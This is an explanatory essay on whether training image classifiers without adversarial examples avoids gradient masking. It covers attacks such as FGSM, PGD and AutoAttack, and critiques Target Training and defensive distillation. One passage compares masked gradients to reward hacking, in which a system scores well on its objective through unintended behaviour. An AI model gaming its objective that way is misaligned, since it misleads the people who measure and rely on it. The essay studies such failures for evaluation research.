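# Does Training Without Adversarial Examples Avoid Gradient Masking?

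## Adversarial examples, attacks and measured robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that score a picture for each class on a fixed list and answer with the highest-scoring class. In a well-known demonstration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a change too faint to notice moved a network's answer from panda to gibbon. The term is about as old as that paper, but *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the wider field to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by editing the e-mails.

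Better attacks have broken many defences against adversarial examples that looked strong when published. To evaluate a defence, researchers usually attack the model and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. Most attacks use the model's gradients, the rates at which its output changes with small changes to each pixel, to decide how to alter an input. In gradient masking, the gradients carry no useful information, so the attack fails and the model looks robust when it isn't. Adversarial training, the best-tested defence, trains a model on inputs that an attack produces, and sometimes the resulting model makes that attack fail without being robust. Some designers of other defences argue that a model trained without any attack can't have learned to do this, so its measured robustness should be real. Whether they are right depends on how attacks work and on what we can conclude when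 one fails.

### Norms, budgets and what the attacker knows

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. Given a natural input x, a distance measure and a small number ε, called the perturbation budget, an input x′ is an adversarial example if it lies within distance ε of x and the model misclassifies it. The definition assumes that a change this small does not alter the true class.

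Distance is usually measured with one of three norms. The L0 norm counts how many pixels changed, the L2 norm is Euclidean distance, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Under an L∞ limit of ε, an attacker may alter every pixel, but no value by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A standard 8-bit image stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the attacker may change each value by up to eight levels.

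Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used a linear model to explain why such small changes to an input can change a model's prediction. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so moving each by 8/255, about 3% of its range, shifts the output by about 96 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects on the output mostly cancel.

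Attackers also differ in what they know. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, which may be a score for every class or just the predicted label. Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluations should be white-box, on the principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. An attack can be untargeted, meaning any wrong class counts as success, or targeted at one particular wrong class.

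### Attacks that follow the gradient

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights θ to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model's output on x gets further from the correct label y. An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, uses this gradient once:

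x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, for each pixel value, so every value moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear model, this would be the best possible attack under an L∞ budget. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 and caused a neural network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

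Neural networks are not linear over the whole range of allowed changes, so a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the altered image after t steps and α is the step size, usually much smaller than ε. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest allowed point. The attack then computes the gradient at the new position and repeats. It often starts at a random point within the budget, and an evaluator can restart it many times.

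Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture was reasonable for the networks they studied, but it does not apply to a network whose gradients give an attack no useful direction, because every restart can fail on such a network.

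### Training with an attack and without one

Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the training data:

minimise over θ: average of L(θ, x, y)

Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, replaces the loss on each image with the worst loss within the budget:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The perturbation δ is whatever the attacker adds to the image. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the procedure approximates it. For each batch of images, it runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the resulting adversarial examples. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack.

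Attack-free training leaves out the inner maximum. It may still aim at robustness by other means, such as added noise, an extra penalty in the loss or an unusual architecture, but no attack supplies training inputs. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which concerns a network built from oscillators, is a recent example. (Purification means cleaning up an input before classifying it.)

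Training without adversarial examples is attractive partly because adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones. The robust models classified 82–94% of unaltered images correctly, against a reference figure of 99.44% for the best ordinary models. Among models whose architectures could be matched directly, the gap was 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points.

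Training on random noise, the simplest attack-free method, gave poor results in an early test. Goodfellow and colleagues used it as a control in their MNIST experiments. The undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, while networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9%. That figure overstates the gain against a determined attacker by an unknown amount, because the model was tested with the same attack used to train it, and FGSM is a weak attack.

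### Why a robust accuracy is only an upper bound

Ideally, a robustness evaluation would measure the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defences, that computing this share is in general intractable. The robust accuracy that papers report is the share of images still classified correctly after a particular attack.

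Measured robust accuracy can overestimate true robust accuracy but not underestimate it. When an attack changes the model's answer on an image, it has found an adversarial example that anyone can check. When the attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed one, and the evaluation counts both cases as robust. If an attack succeeds on 40 images out of 100, true robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack might lower the measured figure to 45% or zero. Proofs of robustness, known as certificates, give a lower bound on true robust accuracy, usually one far below it.

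To avoid relying on a single attack, an evaluator can run several different ones and count an image as robust only if they all fail. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which does this with four attacks whose settings are fixed so that evaluators can't tune them badly.

- APGD with cross-entropy is PGD with an automatic step size, applied to the loss that most classifiers train on. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, returning to the best point so far. It needs gradients.
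- Targeted APGD uses the same search with a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn. The loss is a ratio of differences between class scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant does not affect it. It needs gradients.
- FAB, from Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. At each step it approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface and moves towards it, while staying close to the original image. It needs gradients too.
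- Square Attack needs none. It uses only the model's output scores.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), the last of these, uses plain random search. Under an L∞ budget, it first adds random vertical stripes that raise or lower each colour value by ε. It then picks a random square patch, resets the changes there to +ε or −ε, and queries the model for its new scores. If the correct class's score has fallen relative to the highest score among the other classes, the attack keeps the change; otherwise it discards it. The squares shrink as the search goes on. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

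Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. The table gives their results for four CIFAR-10 models: the adversarially trained network of Mądry et al., and one each from Pang et al., Chan et al. and Xiao et al. (all 2020). The budget is 8/255, or the nearly identical 0.031 for the last model. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

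| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

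On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a point, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, finds somewhat fewer adversarial examples. The attacks disagree much more in the other rows. The Pang model appears to have 89% robust accuracy when tested with cross-entropy APGD alone, but its actual robust accuracy is 0%. On the Xiao model, FAB finds no adversarial examples, and Square Attack finds more than any of the three gradient attacks.

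AutoAttack is still the usual test of adversarial robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* describes it as the current standard tool, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) credits its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* score between 27% and 64% against AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 8/255, but these scores are upper bounds on their true robustness. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence, not the ultimate one.

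### Transfer attacks

An attacker can also use another model's gradients instead of the target's. Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, even if the two have different architectures and training data. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs FGSM or PGD on a model they control and then tries the resulting examples on the target.

An attacker who has no suitable model can train one. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes training substitutes to imitate digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using only the labels they returned for chosen inputs. After 800 queries, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the FGSM examples made on a simple substitute, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. The perturbation budget was large, at 0.3, and the models had no defence. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the method to other kinds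 of classifier, including ones that have no gradient.

Transfer attacks are normally weaker than direct attacks against a well-defended model. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy under transfer attacks, compared with 46% under direct ones. Transfer attacks are still useful in an evaluation because they do not use the target's gradients, so masking those gradients cannot interfere with the search for adversarial examples.

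### Gradient masking

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* introduced the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Adversarial examples still exist near the input, but the model's gradients do not lead an attack to them. Carlini and colleagues observe that an attack can fail in this way even if the set of adversarial perturbations has not shrunk.

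A toy example shows how a small change to an input can flip a classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier has one input x, between 0 and 1, and answers "bright" if x exceeds 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. Its score for "bright" rises smoothly with x. Take x = 0.52, which is correctly classified as bright, and suppose the attack can change x by at most 0.03. The loss rises as x falls, so the gradient is negative and FGSM moves x down to 0.49. The answer changes to "dark", so the attack succeeds.

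If the model now rounds x to two decimals before classifying it, the boundary shifts only from 0.5 to 0.505, because anything below 0.505 rounds to 0.50 or less. The input 0.49 is still within the budget and still classified as "dark", so the model is as vulnerable at 0.52 as it was before. But every x between 0.515 and 0.525 now rounds to 0.52 and gets the same score, so the derivative there is zero, as it is everywhere except at the isolated points where the rounded value jumps. PGD therefore takes a step of zero, and an evaluation that relied on it would record the model as robust at 0.52.

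In this example, PGD with a random starting point would succeed about a quarter of the time, since a quarter of the allowed range lies below 0.505. With thousands of pixel values instead of one, a lucky start is far less likely. The other kinds of attack would succeed easily. Square Attack would try 0.49 or 0.55 and need at most another guess or two, and a transfer attack would find 0.49 on an unrounded copy of the classifier and use it against the original.

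Real defences have worked the same way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe a family of defences that put a processing step in front of an ordinary classifier. The step returns nearly the same image but has no usable derivative. Croce and colleagues exclude models with zero gradients from their leaderboard, such as those that round their inputs to a few levels, because standard attacks cannot measure their robustness properly. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) compares such defences to a classifier that reports only its top label instead of probabilities, which leaves every error in place but gives the attacker fewer clues about where the errors are.

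Nobody trained the rounding step, on adversarial examples or on anything else. It masks the gradient all the same.

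## The argument that training without attacks avoids masked gradients

The rounding step masks gradients as a result of the defence's design. The argument for attack-free training concerns masking that a network develops during training. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" only for the first kind, where the design necessarily hides the gradient.

Adversarial training scores a network on images that an attack computes from the network's gradients. The score can improve because the network becomes robust, or because its gradients change so that the attack produces harmless images. The argument is that if training uses no attack, changing the gradients in this way doesn't improve the score, so there is no reason to expect training to do it. If an attack later fails on the network, it would then probably be because the network is robust.

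The argument's claim about adversarial training has good experimental support, at least for weak training attacks. The inference from that claim to real robustness has much weaker support.

### Two ways to lower the loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, worked out the problem for training with single-step attacks such as FGSM. Write x′ for the image that FGSM makes from x. Training minimises the average of L(θ, x′, y), and a flexible enough network can bring this close to zero in two ways:

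robust: L(θ, x′, y) ≈ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

degenerate: L(θ, x′, y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The training loss can be equally low in the robust and degenerate solutions. In the robust solution, FGSM finds nearly the worst perturbation in the budget and it does no harm, while in the degenerate one, harmful perturbations remain but FGSM misses them. FGSM relies on the loss rising in a roughly straight line away from x, so a sharp bend in the loss close to each image is enough to make it fail. Tramèr and colleagues compare the degenerate solution to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designers did not want.

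They found the degenerate solution in an Inception v3 network, a large image classifier, that had trained on single-step adversarial examples. To check the direction of the single-step attack, they compared its perturbations with those of a multi-step attack. The average cosine similarity was 0.13 for an ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradients had a larger average norm (0.17 against 0.10), but they didn't point in a useful direction for an attack.

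Transfer attacks also suggested that the gradients were masked. A direct single-step attack made the adversarially trained network misclassify 26.6% of images, while examples crafted on an undefended Inception v4 made it misclassify 36.3%. An attacker with no access to the network did better than one with full access, which shouldn't happen when the gradients are informative.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) write in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that adversarial training "tends to inadvertently learn to do gradient masking". That claim is too broad to cover training with a good multi-step attack. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) tested CIFAR-10 networks trained on either single-step (FGSM) or multi-step (PGD) examples. A network trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255 scored 77% under FGSM at 8/255 and 0% under both PGD and AutoAttack.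 A network trained on PGD examples at 8/255 scored 35% under FGSM, 29.5% under PGD and 27.5% under AutoAttack. The small differences between these last three scores suggest little masking. So if training without attacks helps avoid masking, its advantage is mainly over single-step adversarial training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The degenerate solution can appear suddenly. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) call it catastrophic overfitting when accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0% during training. Whether this happened depended on small changes to the training attack. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training that started each attack from the clean image ended with 0% accuracy under PGD. Starting from a random point within the budget gave 44%, and a slightly larger step of 10/255 gave 46%, but a step of 16/255 gave 0% again. All of these networks classified about 85% of unaltered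 images correctly, so accuracy on those images did not reveal the failure.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such run as it collapsed. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Testing only with FGSM, the attack used in training, would have suggested that robustness had doubled.

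They traced the collapse to a loss of local linearity, which they measured as

gradient alignment = average of cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. A value of 1 means that the gradient points the same way throughout the neighbourhood of the image, and FGSM then finds the worst perturbation exactly. Near 0, the gradient at the image is no guide to the gradient a short distance away. Alignment dropped sharply at the moment of collapse. Adding a term to the loss that keeps alignment high prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that non-linearity causes it. The random start of Wong and colleagues only postponed the problem: it extended the workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%.

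The collapse can also happen with attacks other than FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reproduced it with another one-step attack, and describes it as overfitting to a weak attack rather than to the training images.

Recent work complicates the idea that the loss rewards masking. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 25 batches and found that the collapse took about 75 batches. Afterwards, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, but a ten-step attack still defeated the network. Pan kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. On a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed end, while robust accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting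 value.

According to Pan, the weights drift into masking along a direction that barely changes the training loss. This is hard to reconcile with the jump in FGSM accuracy, which Pan also observed, because classifying far more of the training attack's images correctly should lower the loss noticeably. If Pan is right, though, the argument for attack-free training is weaker than it looks, because masking can then appear even when training doesn't reward it.

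### What changes when the attack leaves the loss

Tramèr and colleagues used reasoning close to the attack-free argument to design their remedy. They added to the training data adversarial examples made on other networks that were already trained and held fixed. The network in training cannot weaken those examples by changing its own gradients, so it has to classify them correctly to lower its loss on them. Tramèr and colleagues inferred only that the network should better resist black-box attacks, not that its gradients would be informative.

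Removing adversarial examples from training removes one reason for gradient masking, but the argument leaves out that it also removes the most direct reason for robustness. Adversarial examples made on a fixed network still push training towards robustness. Clean images alone don't push either way, because a network can have the same low loss on them whether it is robust, fragile, or fragile with masked gradients. Any robustness must then come from another part of the method, which may affect the gradients too.

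There are other reasons to want attack-free training that don't depend on masking. One is speed, since an attack of N steps makes training about N times slower. When Wong and colleagues timed the original PGD training code for CIFAR-10 on their hardware, it took 4,966 minutes. A better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic cut PGD training to 69 minutes and FGSM training to 12, so dropping the attack now saves less than it once did for networks of that size. The saving is still considerable for the largest models. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports that its oscillator network took 358 times less compute to train than a leading adversarially trained model.

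The other reason is that adversarial training tailors a defence to the attack and perturbation budget its designers chose. Kurakin and colleagues point out that a network trained to resist small changes to every pixel may not resist large changes to the background, even when those changes would not confuse a person.

A designer can have these motives without assuming that the result is free of masking. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the attack with a penalty on a set of directions in the input, recomputed at each training step. Each pass through the data takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. Training never computes a gradient with respect to the input, but the paper still tests for masking. Adversarial examples transferred from other networks were considerably less effective than ones made on the defended network,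 as one would expect if the defended network's gradients were informative.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Someone who says that a defence "doesn't rely on attacks" may mean that its training uses none, that nobody tuned it against an attack, or that its measured robustness is real. Readers can check whether training uses an attack by looking at the training code. Whether anyone tuned the defence against an attack depends on the project's whole history, including the versions its designers discarded. Whether the robustness is real depends on the finished network and which perturbations change its answers.

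#### Choosing between versions

A defence can be fitted to an attack without being trained on adversarial examples. Researchers usually try many versions of a method and keep the one with the best robust accuracy, so the attack used to measure that accuracy influences which version they choose.

Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model on clean images, and each has a 5% chance of masking its gradients by accident. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the masked version scores 70% under PGD and the others score 30%, the team will keep the masked one. Choosing between versions by PGD score therefore favours masking, even though nothing in the individual training runs did.

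This kind of selection is routine in adversarial training. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) chose its best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) by accuracy under ten-step PGD on the test set. Pan describes a benchmark of 21 fast training methods that selects each method's checkpoint by ten-step PGD on held-out images. Designers of attack-free defences make similar choices. The oscillator network's designers, for example, compared three pretraining methods and adopted the one with the highest robust accuracy.

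The harm from checkpoint selection depends on the attack used. In Pan's experiment, selecting by three-step PGD would have favoured the collapsed network, which scored 86% under that attack, while ten-step PGD would have rejected it. A stronger attack rules out some masked networks but still favours any whose masking makes that attack fail, so an evaluator needs to test the final network with attacks that were not used to choose it.

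#### Masking as a side effect

A network can have masked gradients even if nobody used attacks to select it. Gomes reports a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean images in the ordinary way, except that the gradients used to update its weights were capped. It scored 54% under FGSM, 11.5% under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack. Without the cap, a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized classifier, scored 3% under FGSM after 20 passes through the data, and one trained for 100 passes scored 43%. Both scored 0% under PGD. Longer training on clean images seems to have been enough to make FGSM much less effective, though each result comes from a single network.

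A penalty in the loss can have the same effect. *SOAR* (2020) adds a term meant to limit how much the loss can rise near each image. When *SOAR* computed the term starting from the clean image, the network's gradients had on average only 1,043 non-zero entries out of 3,072. PGD under an L∞ budget uses the sign of each entry, so it had no direction in which to change about two-thirds of the colour values. When *SOAR* started from a point one PGD step away, 3,069 entries were non-zero, almost the same as for a network trained on full PGD attacks. Adding a small amount of attack to training went with more usable gradients, the reverse of what the argument predicts.

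Masking can also appear against attacks that training never included. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) examined a handwritten-digit classifier trained on PGD examples with an L∞ limit. Under PGD with an L2 limit, it seemed more robust than a network trained specifically for L2. But gradient-free attacks found adversarial examples that PGD had missed because the loss was mostly flat, with step-like jumps. The training loss included no L2 attack, so training did not reward defeating one. Reinforcement learning without any attacks has also raised accuracy under PGD, but *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) reports that examples transferred from ordinary networks still fool the resulting networks.

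A network with masked gradients can still be robust. Tramèr and colleagues note that turning every pixel of a handwritten digit black or white makes a network about as robust as adversarial training does, without using attacks in training. Most pixels in these images are already close to black or white, so a change of 0.3 rarely moves one across the midpoint. The robustness is real, even though the black-or-white step masks gradients just as rounding does. PGD would fail on both this network and a fragile one with the same step in front, but for different reasons. Knowing how each was trained wouldn't help an evaluator tell them apart, so the evaluator has to attack both another way.

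### Target Training

Target Training shows how closely a defence can depend on an attack that never enters its training. Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, designed it against attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that works. The best known of these, the Carlini–Wagner attack, minimises

‖δ‖ + c · (a loss that falls as x + δ becomes misclassified)

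where c sets the balance between the two terms. A further setting, κ, controls how decisively the wrong class must win. With κ = 0, the attack can stop as soon as the answer changes.

Lindqvist gives a ten-class network twenty outputs. Each training batch contains every clean image twice, once with its usual label i and once with the label i + 10. After training, a fixed final layer adds outputs i and i + 10 to give the score for class i. Training uses no attacks, but the extra labels are meant to mislead them. Because each cat image is labelled "cat" and "second cat" equally often, training loss is lowest when the network gives each label a probability of about one half. A tiny change to the image can then switch the prediction from one to the other. An attack on the twenty outputs would stop there because the predicted label had changed, but the final layer would still output "cat".

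Lindqvist says the aim is to steer where attacks converge, and an earlier paper on the method is titled *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020). Although the loss doesn't include an attack, the designer chose the labels with attacks in mind.

The defence covers only attacks that minimise the perturbation. For PGD, FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack with a higher κ, Lindqvist goes back to training on attack-generated examples. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly. The undefended network scored 84.3% with no attack.

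| Attack | Attack examples used in Target Training | Target Training | Adversarial training | Undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, L2, κ = 0 | No | 84.8 | 22.8 | 8.5 |
| DeepFool (also seeks the smallest change) | No | 86.6 | 24.0 | 8.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L∞, κ = 0 | No | 21.3 | 21.4 | 23.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2, κ = 40 | Yes | 76.4 | 69.1 | 7.9 |
| FGSM | Yes | 72.0 | 71.8 | 17.6 |
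| PGD | Yes | 7.1 | 76.2 | 10.9 |

The 84.8% in the first row is very unlikely to be real robustness. The Carlini–Wagner attack can make its changes as large as it needs, and large enough changes can turn any image of a cat into an image of a dog. A working attack should therefore succeed on nearly every image, and the useful measurement is how large the changes had to be. High accuracy suggests that the search stopped early, which the duplicate labels are designed to cause. Giving the attack ten times as many iterations left accuracy at 84.9%.

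The other results give the defence little support. The L∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack also minimises the perturbation, and Target Training did slightly worse against it than no defence did. Target Training scored 7.1% under PGD, below the undefended network, even with PGD examples in its training data. Lindqvist attributes this to the small size of the networks and expects larger ones to do better.

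Lindqvist also tried an attack adapted to the defence that generated adversarial examples on a copy of the network without the final summing layer. Accuracy under the κ = 0 attack was 84.7%. But removing that layer exposes the twenty outputs, where the duplicate labels are most likely to catch an attack. An attacker who understood the method would treat both "cat" outputs as correct and try to lower their sum.

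The comparison networks also show signs of trouble. The adversarially trained one scored 76.2% under direct PGD but only 10.0% on PGD examples transferred from the undefended network, a strong sign of masked gradients. When Lindqvist set the Carlini–Wagner attack to target a randomly chosen wrong class, the undefended network still scored 84.0%. Lindqvist concludes that targeted attacks are weak, but the attack was probably not working properly, since Kurakin and colleagues report that a simple iterative attack almost always reaches its target class if it runs for long enough.

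## How training on clean data can still mask gradients

Lindqvist chose Target Training's labels to mislead attacks. More often, masking is a by-product of factors such as an unusual component, very confident outputs or noise in the training updates.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

Athalye and colleagues sort obfuscated gradients into three categories: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding.

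Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The rounding step described earlier shatters the gradient, and numerical errors can too. A fully differentiable network can also have shattered gradients if following its gradient doesn't lead to the high-loss points within the budget.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. If a classifier crops each image at random before scoring it, the gradient from one run applies only to that crop, and the next run will use a different one. An attacker can overcome this by averaging the gradients from many runs.

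Vanishing and exploding gradients usually arise when a defence runs a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the passes. Over 100 passes, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰ if each pass halves it, and grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷ if each pass multiplies it by 1.5.

Athalye and colleagues looked for these effects in nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, though none came with a formal certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely, reducing accuracy to 9% or less, and partly broke the seventh, a digit classifier that kept 55% accuracy.

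The two defences that did not obfuscate their gradients were both forms of adversarial training, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument for attack-free training. The sample has only nine defences, and some of the other seven papers also proposed adding adversarial training, but the masking in those seven came from the rest of the design.

### Confidence that rounds the gradient to zero

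A network with no unusual components can lose its gradient by becoming too confident. The last step of most classifiers is the softmax function, which turns the raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Croce and Hein give its gradient with respect to the image:

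∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ, summing over the wrong classes i

When the network is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the loss gradient is tiny. PGD under an L∞ budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so small entries alone don't stop it, but it fails when the computer rounds them to exactly zero.

Suppose a model has two classes and the correct class's logit is 110 higher. The wrong class then has a probability of about exp(−110), or 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as zero. The correct class gets a probability of exactly 1, so the loss and its gradient are exactly 0 and PGD doesn't move.

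Dividing both logits by 10 leaves the larger one larger, so the network gives the same answer on this and every other image. But the margin is now 11, the wrong class has a probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the gradient has a sign that PGD can follow. PGD therefore has a better chance of succeeding, even though the network is exactly as robust as before.

Croce and Hein tested a published CIFAR-10 defence for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant left every decision unchanged but let PGD find many more adversarial examples.

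Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can always lower the loss further by making its logits larger. Ordinary training on clean images therefore pushes networks toward the large margins that cause masking, contrary to the argument for attack-free training.

#### Defensive distillation

The best-known example is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The defender does not need to generate any adversarial examples, as *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) points out. The method has four steps:

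1. Train a network, the teacher, with its logits divided by a constant T (the temperature) before the softmax.
2. Run the teacher on the training images and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing by T.
4. Use the second network with T set to 1.

With T at 100, the second network needs logits about 100 times larger than usual to reach the same confidence during training. The last step removes the division by T but keeps the large logits, so the network's outputs saturate.

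Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5% on one network. They attributed this drop to the gradients shrinking by a factor of 10³⁰. Saturation can shrink gradients that much, since raising the logit margin by about 69 divides the wrong class's probability by about 10³⁰.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) checked the logits directly in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. On handwritten digits, the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. Against distilled networks, an existing attack that changes as few pixels as possible had succeeded on only 0.45% of images. After Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T before the softmax and made two other small changes, the attack reached its target class on 96.4% of images, altering 4.7% of the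 pixels on average.

The same modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network. This shows that the original result was a poor measure of robustness. It doesn't show that distillation made the network weaker, because Carlini and Wagner had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) followed with three new attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. The Carlini–Wagner loss compares logits directly:

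(highest logit among the wrong classes) − z_y

A loss computed directly from the logits avoids the softmax, so high confidence can't make it round to zero. Very large logits could still distort the loss, but the ratio in AutoAttack's targeted loss prevents this.

#### Ballot classifiers with no defence at all

Distillation enlarges the logits through an unusual training procedure, but an easy enough task can enlarge them too. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. They used standard training and no defence. This task is easy, and their networks classified at least 99.9% of clear examples correctly.

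They ran 20-step PGD on 500 marked and 500 empty bubbles. A ResNet-20 trained only on clear marks had a gradient of exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 images. A three-layer network had a zero gradient for all 500 marked bubbles but none of the empty ones.

To confirm the cause, Mahmood and colleagues traced the calculation for two similar-looking marks. The first had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, which gives the wrong class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The calculation returned zero because that is below the range that 32-bit numbers cover at full precision. The second had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which gives the wrong class a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, and its gradient was not zero. A random start does not reliably fix the problem, because the gradient can be zero again at later steps.

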